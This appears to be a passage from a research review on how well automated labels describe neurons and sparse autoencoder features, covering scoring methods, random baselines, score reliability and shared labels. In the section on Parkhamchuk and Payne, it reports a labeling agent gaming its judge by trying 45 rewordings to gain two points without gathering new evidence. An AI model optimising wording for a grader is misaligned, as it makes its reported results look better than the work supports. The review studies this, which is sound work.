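Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring labels could serve as rules for membership. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 OpenAI labels that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were 0.6% of OpenAI's labels.

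They measured two kinds of error:

- Precision is the share of test sentences fitting the label on which the neuron was active. GPT-3.5 listed about 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence.
- Recall is the share of test sentences activating the neuron in which the activating words fit the label. The researchers found these sentences in a large collection of text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words fit.

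On average, the neurons were inactive on 36% of the sentences that fit their labels (precision 0.64), and half of the sentences that activated them didn't fit their labels (recall 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. A label that correctly described a neuron's strong activations would still have low recall if the neuron was weakly active on many other things. Precision also depended on which words GPT-3.5 listed. A rare color such as magenta counted as much as a common one, so precision in ordinary text could be higher or lower. But neither point makes the labels accurate rules for membership, because such rules should hold for weak activations and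 rare words too.

Among these 300 labels, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a researcher couldn't have used the scores to find the most accurate ones. All of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so this result doesn't show whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.1.

### How a wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an example. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The neuron is active on only half of what the label covers, so the label's precision is 0.5.

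OpenAI calculated the simulation score from ten excerpts: five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", and the judge correctly predicts activity there. The judge will make a mistake only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes it is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the error goes undetected and the label can get a perfect score. An even chance of including "2001" at least once would require nearly 700 random excerpts. In Huang and colleagues' precision test, by contrast, about half of the sentences would contain it.

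Newer scores have the same weakness. Paulo and colleagues scored labels on 100 passages that activated a feature and 100 that didn't. If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the second set has about a 10% chance of including it, and a single mistake would lower accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, acknowledges on its blog that such scores are biased toward recall and that sampling counterexamples at random is a problem.

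Asking a model to write test sentences helps, but the sentences may not cover every case. In EleutherAI's example, a model testing a label about the word "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and miss "won't stop".

### Labelers that see more and test their guesses

Labelers now often see a wider range of examples. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on a feature's top examples with labels based on examples from its whole range of activity. Judges using the top-example labels were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature, but worse at recognizing passages that activated it weakly. The labels based on the whole range scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be informative. Given the wider samples, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote labels that scored about as well as those written by a person.

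Other labelers are agents, which test a guess and revise it. Liu and colleagues' agent writes prompts that should activate the feature if its label is right, along with similar prompts that shouldn't, and runs both through the model. The label's input score is the harmonic mean of the share of prompts that activate the feature when they should and the share that don't when they shouldn't. On 100 features, the agent's labels scored 91.4%, while labels from SAGE, an earlier agent, scored 78.3%.

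This is a better test than random counterexamples because a label such as "years 2000 and 2001" would fail quickly. But it can miss a second meaning. The earlier feature was active on both years and prices, yet the label "years" could score 100% if the similar prompts contained other four-digit numbers instead of prices. The agent also revises its labels in response to these scores, so part of its lead over SAGE may come from fitting its labels to the test.

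In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label new features without using examples. They insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and have the model describe the feature. Their best model's labels agreed with existing ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. The researchers argue that labels based on examples are superficial, but they trained their model on such labels, so it may have learned the same mistakes.

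### When careful labels score worse

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, and judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven left out that the feature was mainly about the model's output, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings" for a feature that was active on tokens ending in "u".

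They then built an agent to fix these problems and asked human experts to label 27 features using all the available tools:

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels did much worse when a language model applied them. The experts labeled one feature as active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate because they covered weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, and that the added detail confused the judge.

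The embedding scores support this explanation. They measure how similar a label is in meaning to the passages, without a judge that has to follow instructions, and on these scores the experts nearly matched the machines. But the experts wrote their labels to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria for a good label, so the claim that these labels were better needs an independent test. It would also help to test whether a stronger judge than Claude Haiku 4.5 could apply the experts' labels.

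The agent learned to write what the judge rewarded. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in a row to gain two percentage points, without gathering new evidence. Running the agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,000 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,000 features, which helps explain why simpler labelers remain common.

### Matching texts that don't activate the feature

A description that fits a feature's examples perfectly can still fail on new text. For example, a feature may be active only on harmful requests but inactive on many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts matching its description on which it is active. This corresponds to Huang and colleagues' precision, although in statistics "sensitivity" usually means recall.

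Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They left out the feature's label so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look unreliable. In early trials, including labels had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Of 1,347 features whose labels had auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts. The other 94% responded to more than half, so Parkhamchuk and Payne are wrong to cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 features that responded to two texts or fewer.

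The new texts seem to have been suitable. People who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

The 6% may understate the problem for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that weren't reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They also found average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger.

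The opposite error occurs when a feature activates on texts its label doesn't cover. The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, gives an example. The two words start with the same four letters but have unrelated meanings, so "coffee" could fit all of a feature's top examples and still be a poor predictor of what activates it. Ronge and colleagues, who studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1, also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes.

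### A test with medical experts

The most favorable results come from a medical search system. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) trained an SAE on embeddings of medical questions and documents. A small medical language model labeled each feature after reading the five documents and five questions that activated it most, plus two documents that didn't activate it.

Five medical experts then read 30 of these labels, each paired with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. The feature was active on half of the passages. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature was active. The AUROC was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen active passage would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one about 92% of the time. The average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages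 correctly, and the other three were active passages misclassified as inactive.

These results show that the best labels can help experts recognize clear members of a group. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores in a dictionary of 3,072. They counted a passage as active only if the feature was among the 20 strongest on it, which excluded weak activations. They did not select inactive passages for their similarity to the label, so many were probably easy to reject. With 30 passages, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

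For a broader set of features, a language model's predictions from the labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the right answers, and 0.23 to 0.33 on collections that the SAE had not seen in training. The experts' correlation was 0.81, but they had easier features and their five opinions were averaged, so the gap doesn't show that they were better judges.

A list of each feature's most distinctive words worked about as well as the written labels, with a correlation of 0.439 compared with 0.440. That makes sense if the features respond largely to particular words. In one search about lab tests for newborns taking retinoid drugs, the passage with the answer recommended blood lipid and liver function tests every three months. The feature labeled "laboratory" was inactive on that passage, apparently because the passage never used the word. This helped push it down to 23rd place, while a passage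 about acne patients came fourth. A doctor who took the label to mean "passages about lab tests" would have misunderstood the feature.

### What the feature does to the output

All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature and leave out the feature's effect on the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the label "periods" would be equally accurate in both cases.

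Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels could identify the neurons that affect an answer. They gave GPT-2 tasks that depended on numbers, verbs, times or places, such as naming the capital of Canada. For each task, they selected neurons whose labels matched it and replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a different prompt. One test used the prompt "The year after 2023 is".

In most tasks, neurons chosen by label had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activity followed the relevant words had far larger effects, so suitable neurons existed but choosing by label missed them. However, the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. A label could therefore correctly describe a neuron's small contribution and still fail this kind of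 test when only that neuron is changed.

One response is to base labels on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. To score such labels, they have the model continue a prompt normally and then with the feature amplified. A judge estimates how probable the label is after reading each continuation:

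score = average of log P(label | amplified text) − log P(label | normal text)

A positive score means the text generated with the feature amplified makes the label more plausible. Paulo and colleagues compare features only at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same words, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. Many features that scored poorly on the input side had clear effects on the output.

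*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two tests for each label, one of what activates the feature and one of how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and some neutral texts. The label passes if the first set has the higher average activation. This is lenient, since "food" could pass for a feature that is active only on pizza if one of the texts mentioned pizza. The output test compares the label with text generated while amplifying the feature and text generated while amplifying two random features.

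A label that correctly describes a feature's effect on the output can score badly on the usual measures. One of Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts concluded that a feature predicts that the next word will relate to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The agent could also amplify features, but rarely did because it didn't improve its scores.

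Liu and colleagues' agent describes the two sides separately. Its output labels scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that labels a feature from changes in word probabilities. The two sides differed in meaning for most of the features the team classified, so a single label would often have misdescribed one of them. *FADE* (2025), a framework that also combines the two kinds of measure, cautions that they often correlate but that this does not imply a causal relationship.

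Amplifying a feature gives causal evidence, but only about the conditions tested. In an example from Anthropic that Ronge and colleagues discuss, researchers set a feature labeled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activation. Claude then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk" when asked how to get to a nearby grocery store. The feature never normally reaches that level, so this result doesn't show what it does in ordinary use. In their own experiments, Ronge and colleagues could also steer a model with features, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

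### Description, membership or causal role?

Machine-written labels are most reliable as descriptions of the examples the labeler saw. Lee's raters rated GPT-4's labels highly, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found only two plainly wrong labels among 50.

The evidence for membership is weaker and depends on which cases count. Experts with good labels can tell strongly active passages from inactive ones, but they can't reliably do the same for weak activations, near misses or new texts. The GPT-2 audit is old, and its figures shouldn't be applied directly to current SAE labels. But the sampling problem it exposed affects any label scored on random counterexamples.

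Labels based only on activating texts don't support claims about a feature's causal role, even when they score highly. Researchers can support such claims with labels based on interventions, for the prompts, layers and strengths they tried.

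## Does a high score show that a name is right?

A high score shows that a judge could use a label to predict where a feature was active in a sample of text. Researchers often draw further conclusions, for example that the language model learned the concept in the label, or that a higher-scoring feature is easier to interpret. The first conclusion requires scores to fall when the model has learned nothing. The second requires a feature to get about the same score when someone repeats the procedure. In studies from 2025 and 2026, scores often met neither requirement.

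### Labels for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on the same models with random weights. They used models from the Pythia series with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

- The trained model was the ordinary one.
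- The step-0 model had the random weights that Pythia's developers saved before training began.
- The re-randomized models had new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, and another randomized those too.
- The control kept the trained weights but received a new random vector for every token, so the same word looked different each time it appeared.

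Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked words.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Someone who saw only the average score could not have told whether the model had been trained. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found earlier, that label scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

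The control helps explain why random models score so well. In an untrained model, "Paris" still has the same input vector every time, and a fixed network turns similar inputs into similar outputs even if its weights are random. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "Paris", and a judge given the label "the word 'Paris'" will predict that feature's activity well. Scores fall sharply when the control removes this consistency.

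Heap and colleagues show the effect for a single layer without a nonlinear function. Suppose an input x combines a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE could recover the same groups of inputs from Wx as from x. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear functions sometimes made the data look even sparser. The researchers leave open whether random language models mostly preserve structure in the text or add to it.

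Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may carry the structure of its inputs forward. If so, the SAE is not at fault, and its features' labels can accurately describe the text. "The word 'Paris'" correctly describes what activates the feature, whether or not the model has learned anything about Paris. The random copies of BERT that Méloux and colleagues tested could predict sentiment for a similar reason.

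Trained models did have different features, but the label scores missed the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. It was usually lower in random models and did not rise in the same way. Entropy can't replace the label score because the control's meaningless features also had high entropy. High entropy and a high label score together are better evidence of learning than either alone.

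Random baselines also do worse on some kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite research on models of chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that text contains ready-made groups because rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not appear as a rare pattern in the input.

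### Random parts inside the SAE

Another way to build a baseline is to keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds its direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
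- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions that can move slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights. Training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE. For each feature, it then used the label to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. Korznikov and colleagues summarize the scores as 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

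In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested two damaged versions of a public SAE for the same language model. The first had a shuffled decoder, so each feature received another feature's direction. The second had random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of features active. The table compares the baselines by what was random in each.

| Baseline | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Label score |
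|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | Random | Trained | Trained | Similar to normal in many settings |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Trained | Trained | Near random | 0.88, normal SAE 0.90 |
| Shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained | Shuffled | 0.79, normal SAE 0.79 |
| Frozen Encoder | Trained | Random | Trained | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Random SAE | Trained | Random | Random | 0.69, normal SAE 0.79 |

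When the language model was trained, the score fell clearly only if the encoder was random. This is expected because the label score is based on when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder alone. The close match between 0.88 and 0.90 therefore shows that the score doesn't depend on a feature's direction. It doesn't show that features with random activation patterns are as easy to label as learned ones, and the Frozen Encoder result suggests that they aren't.

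Still, 30% is a high share for features whose activation patterns were mostly fixed at random. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be about 22,000. Korznikov and colleagues found features in their baselines with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A paper that printed only its best examples could include many features like this.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still put a lot of information into its directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its starting directions lying within the permitted distance of a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a direction can carry information about a concept without matching it that closely. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can set u to any direction perpendicular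 to r. Its similarity to u is then 0.6, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

### Accurate labels on features that don't work

A feature's direction matters for changing the model's behavior. RAVEL, one test of this, starts with a statement such as "Paris is in France". The researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French.

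Chanin's shuffled decoder had the same label score as the original SAE, 0.790, but its score for such edits fell from 0.697 to 0.290, no better than the random SAE's 0.291. The labels stayed accurate because the features were still active on the same texts. Someone who chose an SAE by its label score would not have known that its features no longer did what their names suggested.

The result shows that label scores can be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness, but not how often this happens, because Chanin broke this SAE on purpose. In ordinary SAEs, training usually improves both the directions and the labels. Chanin also cites studies in which simpler methods did better than SAE features, with ordinary classifiers better at detecting concepts in a model's activations and prompting better at steering a model's answers.

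Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the fully trained SAE on editing, scoring 0.73 to the SAE's 0.72. The other baselines did worse. Across three sets of activations from two language models, the fully trained SAEs edited significantly better than a baseline in 20 of 30 comparisons. Editing scores therefore separate learned from random features better than the Soft-Frozen Decoder result suggests, though not reliably.

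A label score covers only the features that the SAE found, so an SAE whose features all have accurate labels may still have missed most of what is in the model. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE, and all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones.

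### Would the score be the same next time?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labeling and scoring of the same features while changing one step at a time. They studied SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, with up to 267 features per experiment. They varied four things:

- the text collection, which was a general mixture, cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
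- the random draw of ten examples from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the model that wrote the label, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, using the original and three paraphrases

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

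The first term is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if features differ and each always gets the same score. It is 0 if all the differences are noise. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor and values above 0.75 as good. The ICCs for detection scores were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
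| Random draw | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Labeling model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label barely changed its detection score, which is reassuring because the score should depend on the label's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, but the ICC was about as high, at 0.87, when GPT-4o-mini wrote paraphrases for Pythia-160M instead. Drawing different examples should not matter either, but it changed the scores so much that little of the original ranking remained.

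Detection was the most stable of the four scores in the study. Fuzzing had ICCs of just 0.24 and 0.27 even when only the wording changed. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but they compared averages over 100 features, which are much less noisy than single scores.

A low ICC across text collections is harder to interpret, because a feature may actually respond to different things in prose and in code. One Apertus feature was labeled "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the general mixture, "Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs" on Wikipedia, and given a label about assembly language on code. Its simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four collections. Like the names for neuron 221, each label fit the collection it came from. A reader who saw only one label and its high score would have had no reason to doubt that it described the feature in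 general.

### Why the averages look stable

Across the five random draws, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. Scores for individual features rose and fell between draws, but the changes mostly canceled out in the average over 239 features. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055, so random changes would move the average by only about 0.055/√239, or 0.004. A paper that reports only the average can therefore look precise even if its scores for individual features are mostly noise.

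Part of the noise comes from the small test. The judge classified about ten texts that activated the feature and ten that didn't, so one more correct answer raised the score by 0.05. That is almost as large as the typical difference between features. Testing each feature on 100 or 200 texts, as other studies do, should give a higher ICC, so the values of 0.18 and 0.07 may not apply to those studies.

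van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but simulation scores were a clear exception. Their average for Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. The average for Apertus-8B ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the draws came in the same order from lowest to highest. Independent errors in more than a hundred features would not produce such swings. Something that all the features in a draw had in common, perhaps the texts used for scoring, must have changed. The ICCs for simulation, which were slightly below zero, partly reflect this shared shift.

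One Pythia feature received nearly identical labels about algebraic equations in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing the labels alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Lists of the most interpretable features

Researchers often use scores to choose which features to inspect or steer. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these choices would stay similar under different conditions by comparing lists of the ten highest-scoring features. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then compared the result with the value for two random lists.

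For detection scores, the overlap between draws was 2.1 times the chance level for Pythia-160M and 1.0 times for Apertus-8B. For both models, fewer than one feature in ten typically appeared on both lists, compared with about nine in ten when only the wording changed. Another draw would therefore produce an almost entirely different list of an SAE's "ten most interpretable features".

The scores on such a list are also too high, because a feature can reach the top through luck. If the ICC is 0.18, a feature that scores 0.10 above average on one draw will score only about 0.02 above average on the next. Repantis and colleagues found the same exaggeration when they picked the largest differences between groups of questions.

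Averaging over several draws reduces the noise. If one draw has an ICC of r, a standard result in statistics gives the reliability of the average of m draws:

R = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

To reach 0.75, a researcher would need about 14 draws for Pythia-160M and 40 for Apertus-8B. That would take a lot of compute for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, but would be manageable for a shortlist. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend at least repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top lists have less than twice the overlap expected by chance.

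### Comparing one SAE with another

The score is much more repeatable for whole SAEs than for individual features. Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, and ran its label score five times on the same SAE, with 1,000 random features each time. The five scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. An average over 1,000 features can be precise even if most of the individual scores are not, so this result is consistent with the low ICCs.

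Chanin calculates that when two SAEs are each tested once, their label scores must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is unlikely to be noise. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 features, which would make the threshold about √5 times as high, or 0.036, if most of the noise comes from which features are sampled. In that case, the gap of 0.02 that they found between the Soft-Frozen and fully trained SAEs in a single measurement could easily be chance.

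Label scores also rose as SAEs trained, as a measure of quality should, but they were poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and no variant scored highest every time. The choice of variant accounted for only 16% of the variance in label scores, and the rest came from the random starting point and from changes during training.

Comparisons between papers are riskier still, because each paper may use its own texts, labeling model and judge. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the choice of text collection alone explained 46% of the variance in detection scores for Apertus-8B and 60% for Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE explained at most 15% of the variance in any score. The studyFs own comparison makes the gap look larger because it adds up the effects of four evaluation choices and compares the total with SAE type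 alone.

Tests of what features do are not necessarily better than label scores. Two other SAEBench tests switch off the features most closely related to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Chanin found that scores on both could fall as an SAE trained. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on one of them than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin advises against using either test. Chanin could not check label scores in the same way because the artificial features had no meaning to put into words.

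### What a score is still good for

Scores are most trustworthy for comparing two labeling methods on the same features, with the same texts and judge. Much of the noise then affects both methods equally, and averaging over many features removes most of the rest. The comparison still favors whichever method suits the judge, as the low scores of Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts showed.

A low score for a single feature is a reason to recheck its label, though the judge or an unlucky sample may have caused the low score. A high score justifies keeping the label as a hypothesis, but not ranking the feature above others with similar scores.

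An average score is easier to interpret next to a random baseline. Chanin's ordinary SAE scored 0.790, only 0.096 above the random SAE's 0.694. The kappa formula, with the random SAE's score in place of chance agreement, gives (0.790 − 0.694) / (1 − 0.694), or about 0.31. By this measure, the ordinary SAE closed less than a third of the gap between the random SAE's score and a perfect score.

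## Does a name pick out one feature or many?

Labels and features may not match one to one, even in an SAE that clearly beats a random baseline. A feature can respond to several unrelated things, like the earlier example that was active on both years and prices. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it makes a short label incomplete. One label can also fit many features, which McCann calls descriptive collision.

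### One label, 101 features

McCann's evidence is the set of 722 hand-labeled features in which "plural nouns" occurs 101 times. The features come from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, and experts labeled them for a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. Just over half of the 235 different labels (129) belong to a single feature, but 593 of the features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other, and 291 (40.3%) share it with at least nine others.

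To measure how far a label narrows the search for a feature, McCann uses information theory. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. That is 0 bits for a unique label and 6.66 for "plural nouns". The average over all the features is

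bits left = Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

where nₐ is the number of features with label a. For this collection it comes to 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader needs. Since 2^2.85 is about 7, a reader who knows a feature's label is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features.

The figure of seven is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very common labels. On an ordinary average, a randomly chosen feature's label fits more than 20 features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the 2.85 bits. But the collection would be ambiguous even if all 235 labels were used equally often, because they would supply only log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits.

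The measure checks only whether two labels are the same string, so serial numbers would supply all 9.50 bits without describing anything. "Promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as different labels although they mean nearly the same thing, so counting labels by meaning would show even more features sharing a label.

### Why detection scores miss shared labels

A label can get a high detection score without distinguishing its feature from others, because the score depends only on the label and on which test texts activate that feature. Suppose feature A is active on "she" at the start of a sentence, feature B is active on "she" anywhere else, and both have the label "she". The test for A uses 100 passages that activate it and 100 random passages that don't. If three of the random passages contain "she" later in a sentence, the judge wrongly picks those three and gets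 98.5% of the answers right. The label can score equally well for B.

McCann proves a narrower result, that two features with the same label and identical activity must get the same score. This follows directly from how the score works. Real features rarely match exactly, so the "she" example is closer to the practical problem.

McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests a label against the feature's closest relatives:

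1. Find the k features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each relative, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the feature but not the relative, and the other activates the relative but not the feature.
3. Give a judge the label and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that the feature is active.
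4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates the feature.

For A and B, both texts in every pair contain "she". A judge given only the label "she" has to guess and will be right about half the time. The label "'she' at the start of a sentence" would bring the score close to 1.

With eight relatives and four pairs each, the judge rates 64 texts. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, which seems too high, since Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages for each detection score. A more serious limitation is that the method needs texts on which the two features differ. If the features are always active together, no such texts exist, and no description of the input can separate them. The formula also counts ties as failures, so if the judge gives both texts the same probability, the score is 0 instead of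 0.5.

McCann didn't run the discrimination score on any features, so this work doesn't show how ordinary labels would score or whether the choice of relatives changes the ranking. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. It is too crude to be useful, because a labeler could avoid the penalty by rewording the label slightly.

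### Would other labels overlap as much?

The 82.1% probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. The labels come from a project on grammar, and the 15 most common, which cover 45% of the features, all concern singular and plural forms or gendered words. A random sample of 722 features from a large dictionary would cover many more subjects and probably repeat fewer labels. But a full dictionary could repeat more labels, because it has many more features to name.

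The experts also added notes to 70 features, and some of these notes distinguish features that share a label. Among the "plural nouns" features, for example, one note mentions algebra and another mentions scientific contexts. McCann's calculation leaves out the notes. More than half of the notes contain words such as "mostly" or "except", so the experts knew that some of their labels were only approximate.

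A feature's location can also identify it without any words. McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but the paper's own count is of combinations of a layer and a component, such as the attention output of one layer. Location helps much more with some labels than with others:

| Label | Features | Locations | Average per location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
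| "Plural animate nouns" | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| "Promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| "She" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "He" | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The ten "she" features are all in the same place, so only a better description or a test of their effects could tell them apart. A label that recurs across layers may be correct each time. McCann accepts that a model may represent the same concept in several layers as it processes a text, and the repeated label would then reflect how the model works.

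McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but didn't measure this. Experts' labels averaged three words, while many machine-written labels are longer and more specific, so exact repeats may be rarer among them. A fair comparison would also have to count labels that mean the same thing, which again requires deciding when two descriptions are synonyms.

### How many meanings does one unit have?

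Polysemanticity was the main reason researchers turned from neurons to SAE features. But in late 2026, several studies argued that neurons are much easier to describe than most researchers had assumed.

The boldest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each rather than one neuron with two jobs.

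"One main job" is also broader than one short label, because Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of the same job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, but the label "iy" wouldn't cover "do it yourself". The percentage also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero when they audited GPT-2's labels, so part of the contrast between their results and Cammarata's comes from their stricter standard.

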